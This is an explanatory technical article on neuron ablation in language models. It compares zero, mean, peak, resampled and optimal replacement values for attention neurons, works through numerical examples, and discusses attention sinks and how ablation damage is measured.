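# Ablating attention neurons in language models: zero, mean, peak and resampled replacement values and their effect on next-token prediction

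## Attention neurons and how next-token prediction is measured

An attention neuron is one of the numbers that an attention head, a standard component of a transformer language model, computes before passing its result to the rest of the network. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers ablate it. As the model runs, they replace the neuron's value with one that carries no information about the current text, and they measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The replacement could be zero, the neuron's average value or its most frequent value, and the measured damage depends on which one the researcher picks.

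### How a language model predicts the next token

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared several of these values in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Two of their models, Meta AI's OPT 1.3B (released in 2022) and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B (released in 2023), were next-token predictors with about 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Such a model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 entries, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face, and Mistral's has 32,000. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" has 0.33, and other words share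 the rest. Such models are causal (or autoregressive), meaning that they predict each token only from the tokens before it. During training, the model makes these predictions over a very large body of text, and its parameters are gradually adjusted to make the actual next token more probable.

The model keeps a vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. The vector has 2,048 numbers in OPT 1.3B and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model has learned for that vocabulary entry. An attention layer then computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer does the same. People usually count each such pair as one layer, so OPT 1.3B has 24 layers and Mistral 7B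 has 32. After the last pair, a linear map turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

Each layer receives only the sum of what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so ablating a neuron changes the input to every later layer. MLP layers process each position separately, so a word near the start of a sentence can affect a prediction near its end only through attention, which moves information between positions.

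Pochinkov and colleagues also tested RoBERTa Large, a masked model, which fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. RoBERTa builds on the training procedure of its predecessor, BERT. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes that procedure, which picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with random vocabulary entries, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to recover the originals. RoBERTa's scores therefore measure how well it restores hidden or replaced tokens, which is in some ways easier than continuing a text because the words after a gap reveal a lot about what is missing.

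### Inside one attention head

An attention layer contains many heads that run side by side. Each has its own learned matrices, and the account of a single head by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, is still the standard one. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i (after a rescaling step called normalisation, which changes nothing below). The head first computes three shorter vectors for each position, a query, a key and a value:

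q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

To work out how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divides by the square root of the head's dimension d, and applies softmax across all the positions j that i may use:

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Without the division, dot products grow with d. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of the two vectors are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and they suspected that such large scores push softmax into a region where training barely moves. In a causal model the head also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that its weight comes out as exactly zero. The weights A_ij then mix the value vectors:

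z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Finally, the output projection matrix W_O turns the short vector z_i into a vector as long as the residual stream, and the head adds this vector, W_O z_i, to the stream at position i.

A head with only two dimensions is enough to see all of this happen. Take a token with two tokens before it. Its query is (1, 1), and the keys of the three positions, in order, are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 1.414, 0.707 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.576, 0.284 and 0.140, so the head draws mostly on the first token and a little on the current one. Let the value vectors be (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Then

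z = 0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.284 × (0, 2) + 0.140 × (−1, 1) = (0.436, 0.708)

This head has two attention neurons, and at this position their activations are 0.436 and 0.708.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and W_O maps the first neuron to the direction (1, 0, 2) and the second to (0, 1, −1). The head then adds 0.436 × (1, 0, 2) + 0.708 × (0, 1, −1) = (0.436, 0.708, 0.164) to the stream. If a researcher overwrites the first neuron with 0, the head adds (0, 0.708, −0.708) instead. In a model of any size, each attention neuron has a fixed direction w in the residual stream, and its activation sets how far the stream moves along that direction. Replacing an activation z with a value c therefore shifts the stream by (c − z)w. It is harder to work out what the later layers do with the shifted stream.

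### What counts as an attention neuron, and how many there are

An attention neuron is one coordinate of z, taken after the weighted sum and before W_O. Pochinkov and colleagues call these "attention pre-out neurons", while programmers often call them "z activations", after the name of the point in the code where one can intercept them. Pochinkov and colleagues' printed formula swaps the query and the key and omits the scaling, but it refers to the same quantity. The individual coordinates of z may not be natural units.

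The number of attention neurons in a model is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer times the number of coordinates per head. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model has 24 layers with 32 heads each and a width of 2,048, which gives 64 coordinates per head (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and 128 coordinates per head (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023, *Mistral 7B*).

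| | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 32 |
| Attention neurons per head | 64 | 128 |
| Attention neurons per layer | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Attention neurons in the model | 49,152 | 131,072 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 8,192 | 14,336 |
| MLP neurons in the model | 196,608 | 458,752 |

To save memory, Mistral's 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, with four heads to a set (Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya, 2026, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*). Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention weights and its own z, so sharing doesn't change the number of neurons. But neurons at the same coordinate in heads that share a set average the same numbers with different weights, so they might resemble each other more than neurons from heads that use different sets.

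In most writing on neural networks, "neuron" means a hidden unit in an MLP layer. The MLP layer in OPT multiplies its input by a matrix, applies the activation function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An MLP neuron in OPT is therefore never negative and often exactly zero, which makes zero seem like a natural "off" value. (Mistral uses a smoother variant, SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the input together and allows negative values.) An attention head has no activation function between the weighted sum and W_O. An attention neuron is a weighted average of the corresponding coordinate of the value vectors, so it can be positive or negative and always lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers it averages. It has no built-in "off" value. Pochinkov and colleagues say they study attention neurons because the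 lack of an activation function that favours positive values makes them harder to analyse.

Researchers also ablate whole heads and whole attention layers. In OPT 1.3B, ablating a head overwrites 64 attention neurons at once, and ablating an attention layer overwrites 2,048. Larger units require fewer experiments, since the model has 768 heads and 49,152 attention neurons, and a person can sometimes describe what a head does. However, a head may carry several unrelated signals on its 64 neurons, and ablating the whole head doesn't separate their effects.

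### Accuracy, loss and perplexity

Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions where the model's most probable token is the actual next token. For a masked model, it is measured the same way on the tokens the model has to recover.

Cross-entropy loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats, and researchers report the average over all positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Every halving of p adds 0.69 nats. Perplexity expresses the same information on another scale, as e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing at random among ten equally likely tokens.

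An ablation can raise a model's loss without changing its accuracy. For example, a vocabulary might consist of three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and a test text might contain the words "She fed the" ten times, followed by "cat" eight times and by each of the other two once. An intact model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and after an ablation it gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. "Cat" is still the most probable token, so top-1 accuracy remains 80%, but the average loss rises from 0.64 to 0.97 nats, most of the way to the 1.10 nats of a model that gives each token one third. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20 nats on the two occasions when the answer is "dog" or "fish", because the ablated model gives those tokens more probability, but the total increase on the eight occurrences of "cat" is larger. An ablation can also change accuracy while barely changing the loss.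 If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.50 to 0.49 and an ablation swaps the two probabilities, the loss on "cat" grows by only 0.02 nats, but a correct prediction becomes a wrong one.

Accuracy can hide a large drop in confidence, and it can exaggerate a tiny change when two tokens are nearly tied. However, a few very bad predictions can dominate the average loss. For example, if the model gave the correct token a probability of one in a million, that token has a loss of 13.8 nats.

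Pochinkov and colleagues report both measures on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Before ablation, OPT 1.3B had a top-1 accuracy of 55.05% and a loss of 2.24 nats (a perplexity of about 9.4), and Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 60.05% and a loss of 1.89 nats (a perplexity of about 6.6).

The gap between 2.24 and 1.89 doesn't directly measure the difference between the two models, because the losses are averages per token and the two models split text into tokens differently. Token counts can differ even when vocabularies are the same size. Kannekanti and colleagues ran the same 1,997 sentences through the vocabularies of Mistral and Meta's LLaMA 7B, which both have 32,000 entries, and counted 29.3 and 30.5 tokens per English sentence. For Telugu, the counts were 203.0 and 311.8. When text is split into more and smaller tokens, each one is usually easier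 to predict. The safe comparison is between an ablated model and the same model intact.

RoBERTa's intact scores are odder, because its accuracy (73.04%) and its loss (3.75 nats) are both far above OPT's. If its loss on correct predictions were zero, its loss on wrong ones would have to average about 13.9 nats. RoBERTa may have been very overconfident when it was wrong, or the two averages may cover different sets of positions. Pochinkov and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch. Either way, RoBERTa's loss is not comparable with the other two models' losses.

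A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability, 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size, has a loss of ln V on any text. This loss is about 10.83 nats for OPT's 50,272 tokens and 10.37 nats for Mistral's 32,000. A loss above ln V is a sign that a damaged model is making confident but wrong predictions, which can be worse than guessing uniformly.

Bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another, provide a more demanding baseline than a uniform guess. If every attention neuron in a causal model is held constant, no information can pass between positions, and each prediction can depend only on the current token (and, in some models, on its position in the text). Elhage and colleagues discuss the simplest model with this limitation, which has no layers, and note that it can at best approximate bigram statistics. Such a model can still learn that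 "Obama" often follows "Barack", so it can predict considerably better than a uniform guess. A model with all its attention neurons ablated could in principle do the same, so if its loss is near or above ln V, the missing context cannot fully explain the result.

### Why researchers ablate, and with what

Researchers usually ablate a neuron to test whether the model's predictions depend on its activations, because recording them shows only what they correlate with.

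In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ablated whole heads to investigate why language models, past a certain point in training, become worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. The decline began at about the time when certain specialised heads appeared, including "induction heads", which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, so these heads were a possible cause. Aoyama and Wilcox switched off heads one at a time by setting their attention weights to zero, which also sets every attention neuron in the head to zero, and checked whether the fit to human reading times recovered. In one small model, on one set of reading data, the fit tended to recover most when they removed the strongest induction heads. The pattern did not hold across other models and data, and they concluded that specific heads could not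 explain the decline, despite the correlation in time.

Ablation also helps engineers prune models, which means removing parts to save memory and computation. They need to know which parts they can remove without making the model much worse, and they too usually set the removed parts to zero.

In all these cases, removing a neuron means putting another number, the replacement value, in its place, because W_O has to multiply something there. The common methods differ in which value they use. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a reference dataset, a body of text that researchers run through the intact model beforehand. Peak ablation, which Pochinkov and colleagues proposed, uses the value that the neuron takes most often on such data. Resampling ablation uses a value that the neuron takes on some other input. Optimal ablation uses the constant that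 gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss.

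## Two sources of damage: lost information and the replacement value

Ablating a neuron can make a model's predictions worse for two reasons. Later layers lose the information that the neuron's activation carried about the text, and they receive a replacement value that may mislead them. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Only deletion reflects how much the model depends on the neuron's information, but the rise in loss includes both effects.

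### Deletion, spoofing and noise

A replacement value can cause wrong predictions by giving the later layers information that fits a different text. Suppose a neuron is positive after a singular subject and negative after a plural one. If a researcher overwrites it with a strongly negative value during "The key to the cabinets", the model may confidently predict "are" instead of "is". A replacement value can also conflict with the untouched neurons' information about the text, giving the later layers a combination of values that never arose in training. The model's predictions may then be bad for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

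Li and Janson use a small example to show how misleading a model differs from depriving it of information. A classifier has two possible inputs and two possible labels, and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. When the component is intact, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. If it lost the component's information and hedged between the labels, it would give each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If a researcher replaces the component's value with the one it takes on the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The component normally produces that value on the other input, so an unnatural activation can't explain the loss.

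Pochinkov and colleagues draw a similar distinction, based on histograms of neuron activations. They hypothesise that each neuron has a default value, typically zero, when the text contains nothing relevant to it, and that its activation deviates from this value in proportion to the features it responds to. Ablation removes the information in those deviations, which should do the same damage whatever constant replaces the activation. It also adds what they call noise. The further the constant is from the default, the further the residual stream moves from its usual states. Later layers may amplify this disturbance, since the stream tends to grow from layer to layer.

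This noise is close to spoofing by conflicting information. The default-value model does not account for a value that fits a different text, which could do harm even if it is close to the default. If the default-value model is right, a histogram of the neuron's activations is enough to find the least damaging constant. But on Li and Janson's account, that constant depends on how the later layers respond, which a histogram does not show.

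### A constant neuron is a bias

Both accounts imply that one constant deletes as much as another. For attention neurons, this follows from a little algebra. Write w_1, …, w_d for the fixed directions of the head's neurons, which are the columns of W_O. The head's output is then

W_O z = z_1 w_1 + … + z_d w_d

Now fix neuron i at a constant c. The output becomes

(the sum of z_j w_j over all j other than i) + c w_i

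The sum in brackets is the head's output with neuron i and column i of W_O deleted. The remaining term, c w_i, is the same vector at every position of every text, so it is a bias. In the two-neuron head from the previous section, the columns were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). Fixing the first neuron at 0.3 leaves 0.708 × (0, 1, −1) from the second neuron and adds a bias of (0.3, 0, 0.6), for a total of (0.3, 0.708, −0.108). *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) proves the general result for any unit that feeds into a linear map. Fixing a set of units is equivalent to deleting all their columns and adding the sum of their biases.

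Fixing the neuron at c instead of c′ changes the output by (c − c′)w_i. Zero, mean and peak ablation therefore delete the same information and differ only by a fixed vector added to the residual stream. Pochinkov and colleagues found that OPT 1.3B predicts worse with half its attention neurons set to zero than with the same neurons set to their peaks. Information lost at those neurons cannot explain this difference.

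A fixed vector can still do a lot of harm because later layers are nonlinear. For instance, it might push the inputs of some ReLU neurons below zero, and those neurons would then stop passing on information unrelated to the ablated neuron.

People who prune networks have used this equivalence for years. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed replacing a unit by its mean and moving the constant into the next layer's bias, expecting this to change the loss less than replacing the unit by zero. In *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the attention and MLP layers of Meta's LLaMA models. With 50% pruning and no retraining, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 31.8 on a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 12.6 for the intact model and 366 under a rival pruning method. The two methods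 also removed different parts of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bias.

### Total ablation and the best constant

Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value, whether constant or random, is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and peak ablation qualify, and so does resampling if the researcher chooses the source text without regard to the current one. Adding random noise to the original activation doesn't qualify, because the sum still depends on the text. Taking the activation from a lightly edited copy of the text doesn't qualify either, because the copy shares most of its words with the original.

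They argue for one particular total ablation, and they assume the measurement is meant to find out how well the model could do without the component. If two methods both remove all the component's information and one does more damage, the extra damage cannot come from the lost information. They conclude that the right measure is the total ablation that does the least damage.

L(a) is the expected loss over texts from a dataset when the researcher holds the neuron at a. Optimal ablation sets the neuron to the constant a* that minimizes L(a). Li and Janson measure the loss against the intact model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the number of nats by which the ablated model's next-token loss would exceed the intact model's if the next tokens followed the intact model's probabilities. It is zero when the predictions stay the same and never negative.

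One might expect a cleverly chosen random value to beat every constant. Li and Janson prove that it can't:

1. Let R be the replacement value in some total ablation, and X the text. The expected loss of the ablated model is an average over both.
2. Take the average over texts first, with R held at one particular value r. Because R is independent of X, knowing that R = r doesn't make any text more or less likely. The average is therefore L(r), the loss from using r as a constant.
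3. Now average over R. The expected loss of the ablation is the average of L(R).
4. By the definition of a*, L(r) is at least L(a*) for every r. An average of numbers that are all at least L(a*) is itself at least L(a*).

Independence matters in step 2. Without it, R could simply be the neuron's own activation, and the "ablation" would do no damage at all.

The argument does not depend on how the loss is computed, so it also covers loss against the true next token Y, the measure that Pochinkov and colleagues report. L(a) then uses that loss, and R must be independent of the pair (X, Y), because a value that was independent of the text but depended on the next token could reveal that token. An activation from an unrelated text meets this condition. The best constant may differ between measures, and an ablation can improve on the intact model when loss is measured against true tokens.

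A neuron has an activation at every position in a text, so r stands for a list of values, one per position. Resampling takes this list from another text. The proof shows that some fixed list does at least as well as resampling, but it doesn't show this for a single number used at all positions. Li and Janson use a separate constant for each position when they ablate one component at a time on short prompts, and one constant for all positions when they search for small sets of components that can do a task. For a group of neurons, the list covers the whole group, and the best constants for the group may differ from the best ones for each neuron alone.

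No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start the constant at the neuron's mean, run a small batch of texts with the neuron held at the constant, and compute the loss. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant. This derivative is the dot product of the neuron's direction w with the gradient of the loss at the residual stream, summed over positions. They keep the model's parameters fixed, move the constant a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with a new batch.

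When they ablate a whole attention head, they place the constants before W_O, so they in effect choose a value for each of the head's attention neurons. A free vector added after W_O could point in directions that the head's output can never take. In GPT-2 small, the constants they found typically caused at most a third as much damage as zero, mean or resampling ablation.

Gradient descent can get stuck, so the constant it finds may be worse than a* and might even be worse than zero or the peak. It also takes much more compute than averaging. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the inner workings of language models, reports that it becomes too slow to use as models grow.

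### A worked example

Near its minimum, a smooth loss curve usually looks like a parabola. Suppose that for one neuron at one position

L(a) = L(a*) + ½(a − 0.1)²

and that the neuron's activations have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64. The best constant is 0.1, and the other replacement values cost more:

| Replacement value | Loss above the minimum | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
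| Zero | ½ × 0.1² | 0.005 |
| Mean, 0.4 | ½ × 0.3² | 0.045 |
| Resampled | ½ × (0.3² + 0.64) | 0.365 |

Resampled values average 0.4, the value used in mean ablation, but they vary, and because the loss is a parabola, bad draws raise it more than good draws lower it. The expected squared distance from 0.1 is the squared distance of the mean plus the variance, so the expected loss from resampling is higher than the loss from mean ablation by half the variance, or 0.32 nats. The effect of peak ablation depends on where the peak is. A peak at 0.2 would raise the loss by 0.005 nats, the same as zero ablation.

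Everything in the last column is spoofing. Asiaee's analysis makes it possible to fill in the deletion as well, and to see why the best constant isn't the mean. He approximates the loss on each text t by its slope g_t and curvature h_t at the neuron's original activation z_t. The best constant is then

(Σ h_t z_t − Σ g_t) / Σ h_t

If the loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, the slopes are zero, because no value can reproduce those predictions better than the original activation. That leaves a weighted average of the activations, with more weight on texts where the predictions are more sensitive to the neuron. Suppose the activation is −0.4 on half of the texts and 1.2 on the other half, which gives the mean and variance above. If the curvature is 1.375 on the first half and 0.625 on the second, the weighted average is (1.375 × (−0.4) + 0.625 × 1.2) / 2 = 0.1.

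The expected loss is 0.275 nats at that constant, compared with 0.280 for zero ablation, 0.320 for mean ablation and 0.640 for resampling. A researcher who resampled would therefore report more than twice the damage caused by the best constant. If the curvature were the same on every text, the best constant would be the mean, and resampling would do exactly twice as much damage as replacing with the mean.

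Zero beats the mean in this example even though the mean is closer to the neuron's activations. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, replace MLP neurons with their means because the expected squared error is then only the variance. Here that error is 0.64 for the mean and 0.80 for zero. But squared error counts all texts equally, and the predictions depend more on the neuron for some texts than for others. Li and Janson show that the mean is the constant that minimizes squared error in the model's output if the output is linear in the neuron and its sensitivity to the neuron is unrelated to the activation, but language models are far from linear.

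The parabola is accurate only for small changes, and moving a neuron from 1.2 to 0.1 may not be small. If the loss levels off far from the minimum, extreme resampled values do less damage than the formula predicts. The curve may also have two valleys. For example, a neuron might be near −1 on some texts and near 1 on others, in a model whose later layers work poorly with anything in between. Its mean would be close to 0, so resampling would do less damage than the mean. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same problem in two dimensions, where the mean of points on a circle is at the centre, not on the circle. The proof still holds, because the better of the two valleys is at least as good as a random choice between them, but half the variance no longer gives the damage from resampling. Ablating thousands of neurons together makes the approximation less reliable still, since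 their combined effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

### Is the best constant the right measure?

If a neuron is at 5 on every text, holding it at 5 changes nothing, so optimal ablation gives it an importance of zero, even though setting it to zero might severely damage the model. Someone who wants a list of every part the network needs could reasonably object to this score. By Li and Janson's standard it is correct, because the neuron carries no information about the text and a bias could replace it. That seems right for an engineer who is pruning the model and can add the bias. For explaining a model, it is more a matter of definition, and Li and Janson concede that they have no fully precise definition of importance and that there may be no way to prove one measure canonical.

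Others prefer values that the model actually produces. Mueller and colleagues build their benchmark on activations from a matched text that differs from the original in a chosen respect. In one task, the model reads an unfinished sentence in which John gives something to Mary, and must supply the name "Mary". They looked for circuits, small parts of the network that can do the task, and scored how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as a perfect score. In GPT-2 small, one search method scored 0.03 with matched texts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In the newer Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.

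This is weaker evidence against constants than it looks, because Mueller and colleagues also evaluated the circuits with matched texts and therefore expected matched texts to do best. Matched texts are also a narrower test. They remove only the information that differs between the two versions, such as which name is correct, so the choice of text largely defines the task.

Another concern is that tuning the constants amounts to training a small part of the model, since a neuron held constant is a bias. Researchers choose the constants to lower the same loss they then use to judge the ablation. If every answer in a dataset is a first name, the tuned constants could add a vector that makes first names more likely. Ablating all of OPT 1.3B's attention neurons would leave 49,152 constants to tune, enough to store a fair amount of information about which tokens are common.

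However, a constant can't help the model tell one text in the dataset from another, which is the information that deletion removes. The mean also carries information about the dataset. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resampled values remove only what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. They regard this as useful for isolating a task, but it also makes the task under test depend on the ablation. So the objection applies to some degree to every value that comes from data. Tuning does add a risk of overfitting to a sample, which researchers can check by measuring the loss on fresh texts. The KL divergence also limits what tuning can gain, since no constant can score better than the intact model.

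Tuning might also find a value that keeps the loss low by activating a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson accept that this could happen but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model with many idle mechanisms would be wasting capacity.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence from a related method, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in activation space so that swapping values along it changes the model's answer. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts in four language models, then trained interventions on a task that requires choosing "he" or "she". For pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models,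 at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The share reached about 30% for one restricted version of the search in Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement.

Optimisation can exploit hidden pathways, but Liu and Chen found few signs of this in most of the unaltered models they checked. Their check can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range. Optimal ablation also tunes a constant, which has much less freedom than a trained direction, and tunes it to preserve the model's predictions instead of changing them, so I would not apply the 81% to it.

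Even the best constant may cause some spoofing. In the two-input example, the later layers might turn every possible value into a probability of 0.99 for one label or the other, so that no constant produces the hedge of 0.5 for each. The best constant would then have an average loss of 2.31 nats, although the missing information accounts for only 0.69. Li and Janson acknowledge that when a component normally carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that produces a hedge. The damage under optimal ablation is therefore best read as an upper limit on the damage from deletion alone.

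Restricting the ablated model to natural states is hardly possible, and it would not solve this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. If they fill a disc of radius 1, for example, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. An unnatural state is harmless if later computation ignores the difference, as when the next weight matrix maps it to zero, while a natural value can do great harm, as in the two-input example. Distance from a neuron's usual activations, which determines the noise in the default-value model, is therefore at best a rough guide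 to spoofing.

Researchers could instead train the model with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Later layers then learn to treat zero as a lack of information, so zero ablation should measure deletion fairly accurately. Li and Janson object that retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one the researcher wanted to study. They add that dropout leads the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each component look less important and the model harder to decompose.

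## Zero ablation and the resting value of an attention neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0 at every position of every text. Pochinkov and colleagues call it the most common form of ablation. It is convenient because the researcher does not have to choose texts or run them through the model beforehand. It also matches pruning, because a neuron held at zero adds no bias, so the ablated model is exactly the model with that neuron's column of W_O deleted.

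Zero ablation turns a neuron off only if the neuron's resting value is zero. If the resting value is 0.5, for example, setting the neuron to zero also adds a constant −0.5w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector.

### The shape of activation distributions

Pochinkov and colleagues plotted histograms of attention neuron activations in RoBERTa, the masked model. Most neurons had a roughly Gaussian or double-exponential (Laplace) distribution around zero. The double-exponential has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. A minority of neurons were not centred on zero, including one with two peaks, neither at zero. They do not report the size of this minority or show histograms for OPT 1.3B or Mistral 7B.

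Some evidence comes from Llama-3-8B, a causal model. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plots activations from three of its layers on web text. The values of the attention neurons, which are the inputs to W_O, had a roughly double-exponential distribution with a single peak at zero.

However, each of these histograms pools all the neurons in a layer, which can hide neurons whose activations are not centred on zero. If half the neurons were centred on 0.3 and the other half on −0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pooled histogram would still have a single peak at zero. Pooling could also produce the double-exponential shape, since a mixture of Gaussians with different widths has a sharp peak and heavy tails.

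Liu and colleagues then used the peak at zero to speed models up. At each token, their method sets the smallest inputs of every attention and MLP matrix to zero, so the computer can skip the corresponding weights. With half of the inputs zeroed, Mistral 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 4.92 to 5.31. This suggests that zero is a good substitute for values already near zero. It is much weaker evidence about zero ablation, which also overwrites the large values. The method is also not a total ablation, because which inputs it zeroes depends on the text.

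They also did not zero anything in the first half of each test text, because most of the damage came from zeroing activations at the initial tokens. In *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to whole texts, then trained a fixed vector, which can be folded into a bias, to bring the model's predictions back towards the original ones. With half of the inputs zeroed, Llama3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to 8.34, and adding the vector lowered it to 7.83. Mistral 7B's perplexity rose from 5.49 to 6.00, and the vector lowered it to 5.86. A fixed vector cannot restore information about the text, so some of the harm from zeroing must have come from a shift common to many texts. But the experiment zeroed inputs throughout the model, so it doesn't show how much of that shift came from attention neurons.

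### Where an off-centre value can come from

One source is a learned bias. OPT and RoBERTa add a fixed vector b to every value vector, which the formula for v_i in the first section left out. Since a head's attention weights sum to one, averaging the value vectors leaves b unchanged:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b) = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + b

Each neuron therefore has its coordinate of b built into its activation at every position.

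Mistral has no such bias, but it can get a similar effect from attention itself. Because the attention weights must sum to one, a head must attend to something even if no earlier token is relevant. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token or on a delimiter such as a full stop. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep attention from mixing information across positions too much.

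Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, split the head's output into a part from the sinks and a part from everything else. If C is the set of sink positions, then

z_i = Σ_{j in C} A_ij v_j + Σ_{j not in C} A_ij v_j

Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", for which the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. The vector that the sinks add to z was nearly identical at every later position. It was also very similar across four other inputs, in early, middle and late layers. Sun and colleagues describe this almost constant vector as an implicit bias.

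A word and a full stop at sink positions contribute the same vector because a few numbers in the residual stream there are enormous. Sun and colleagues call these numbers massive activations, and define them as having a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median or more. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median is 0.2.

Before the head computes its value vectors, normalisation divides the stream at each position by the root mean square of its 4,096 entries. Suppose the first two of these numbers belong to the first token and the other two to the full stop. The root mean square is then about 47.6 for the first token and 14.6 for the full stop. After the division, both tokens have magnitudes of about 55 and 33 in the same two dimensions, and nearly everything else is close to zero. The two vectors are now almost identical,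 so the tokens' keys and values are too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same process, tracing the massive activations to a few early MLP layers and finding that normalisation turns different sink tokens into nearly the same vector.

If the sink's value vector has 0.5 in a neuron's coordinate and the head gives the sink a weight of 0.6, the sink adds 0.30 to the neuron's activation. If the rest of the text contributes zero on average, the histogram is centred on 0.30. A head that alternates between sink weights of 0.9 and 0.2 could produce two peaks, near 0.45 and 0.10, which might explain RoBERTa's two-peaked neuron. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that heads in BERT concentrate on the token that separates passages, but Pochinkov and colleagues did not trace their off-centre neurons to a cause.

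### How large the constant is

The sink's value vector is short, so its contribution is small relative to its attention weight. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The median length at the first token was 5% to 30% of the typical length in the same head.

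There is a simple reason to expect this in a head that has to produce almost no output. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, consider a sink s that receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, in a head whose output has a length of at most δ. The other tokens share a weight of at most ε, so if no value vector is longer than V, they can cancel at most εV of the sink's contribution. Hence

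(1 − ε)‖v_s‖ ≤ δ + εV, or ‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With V = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.22 long.

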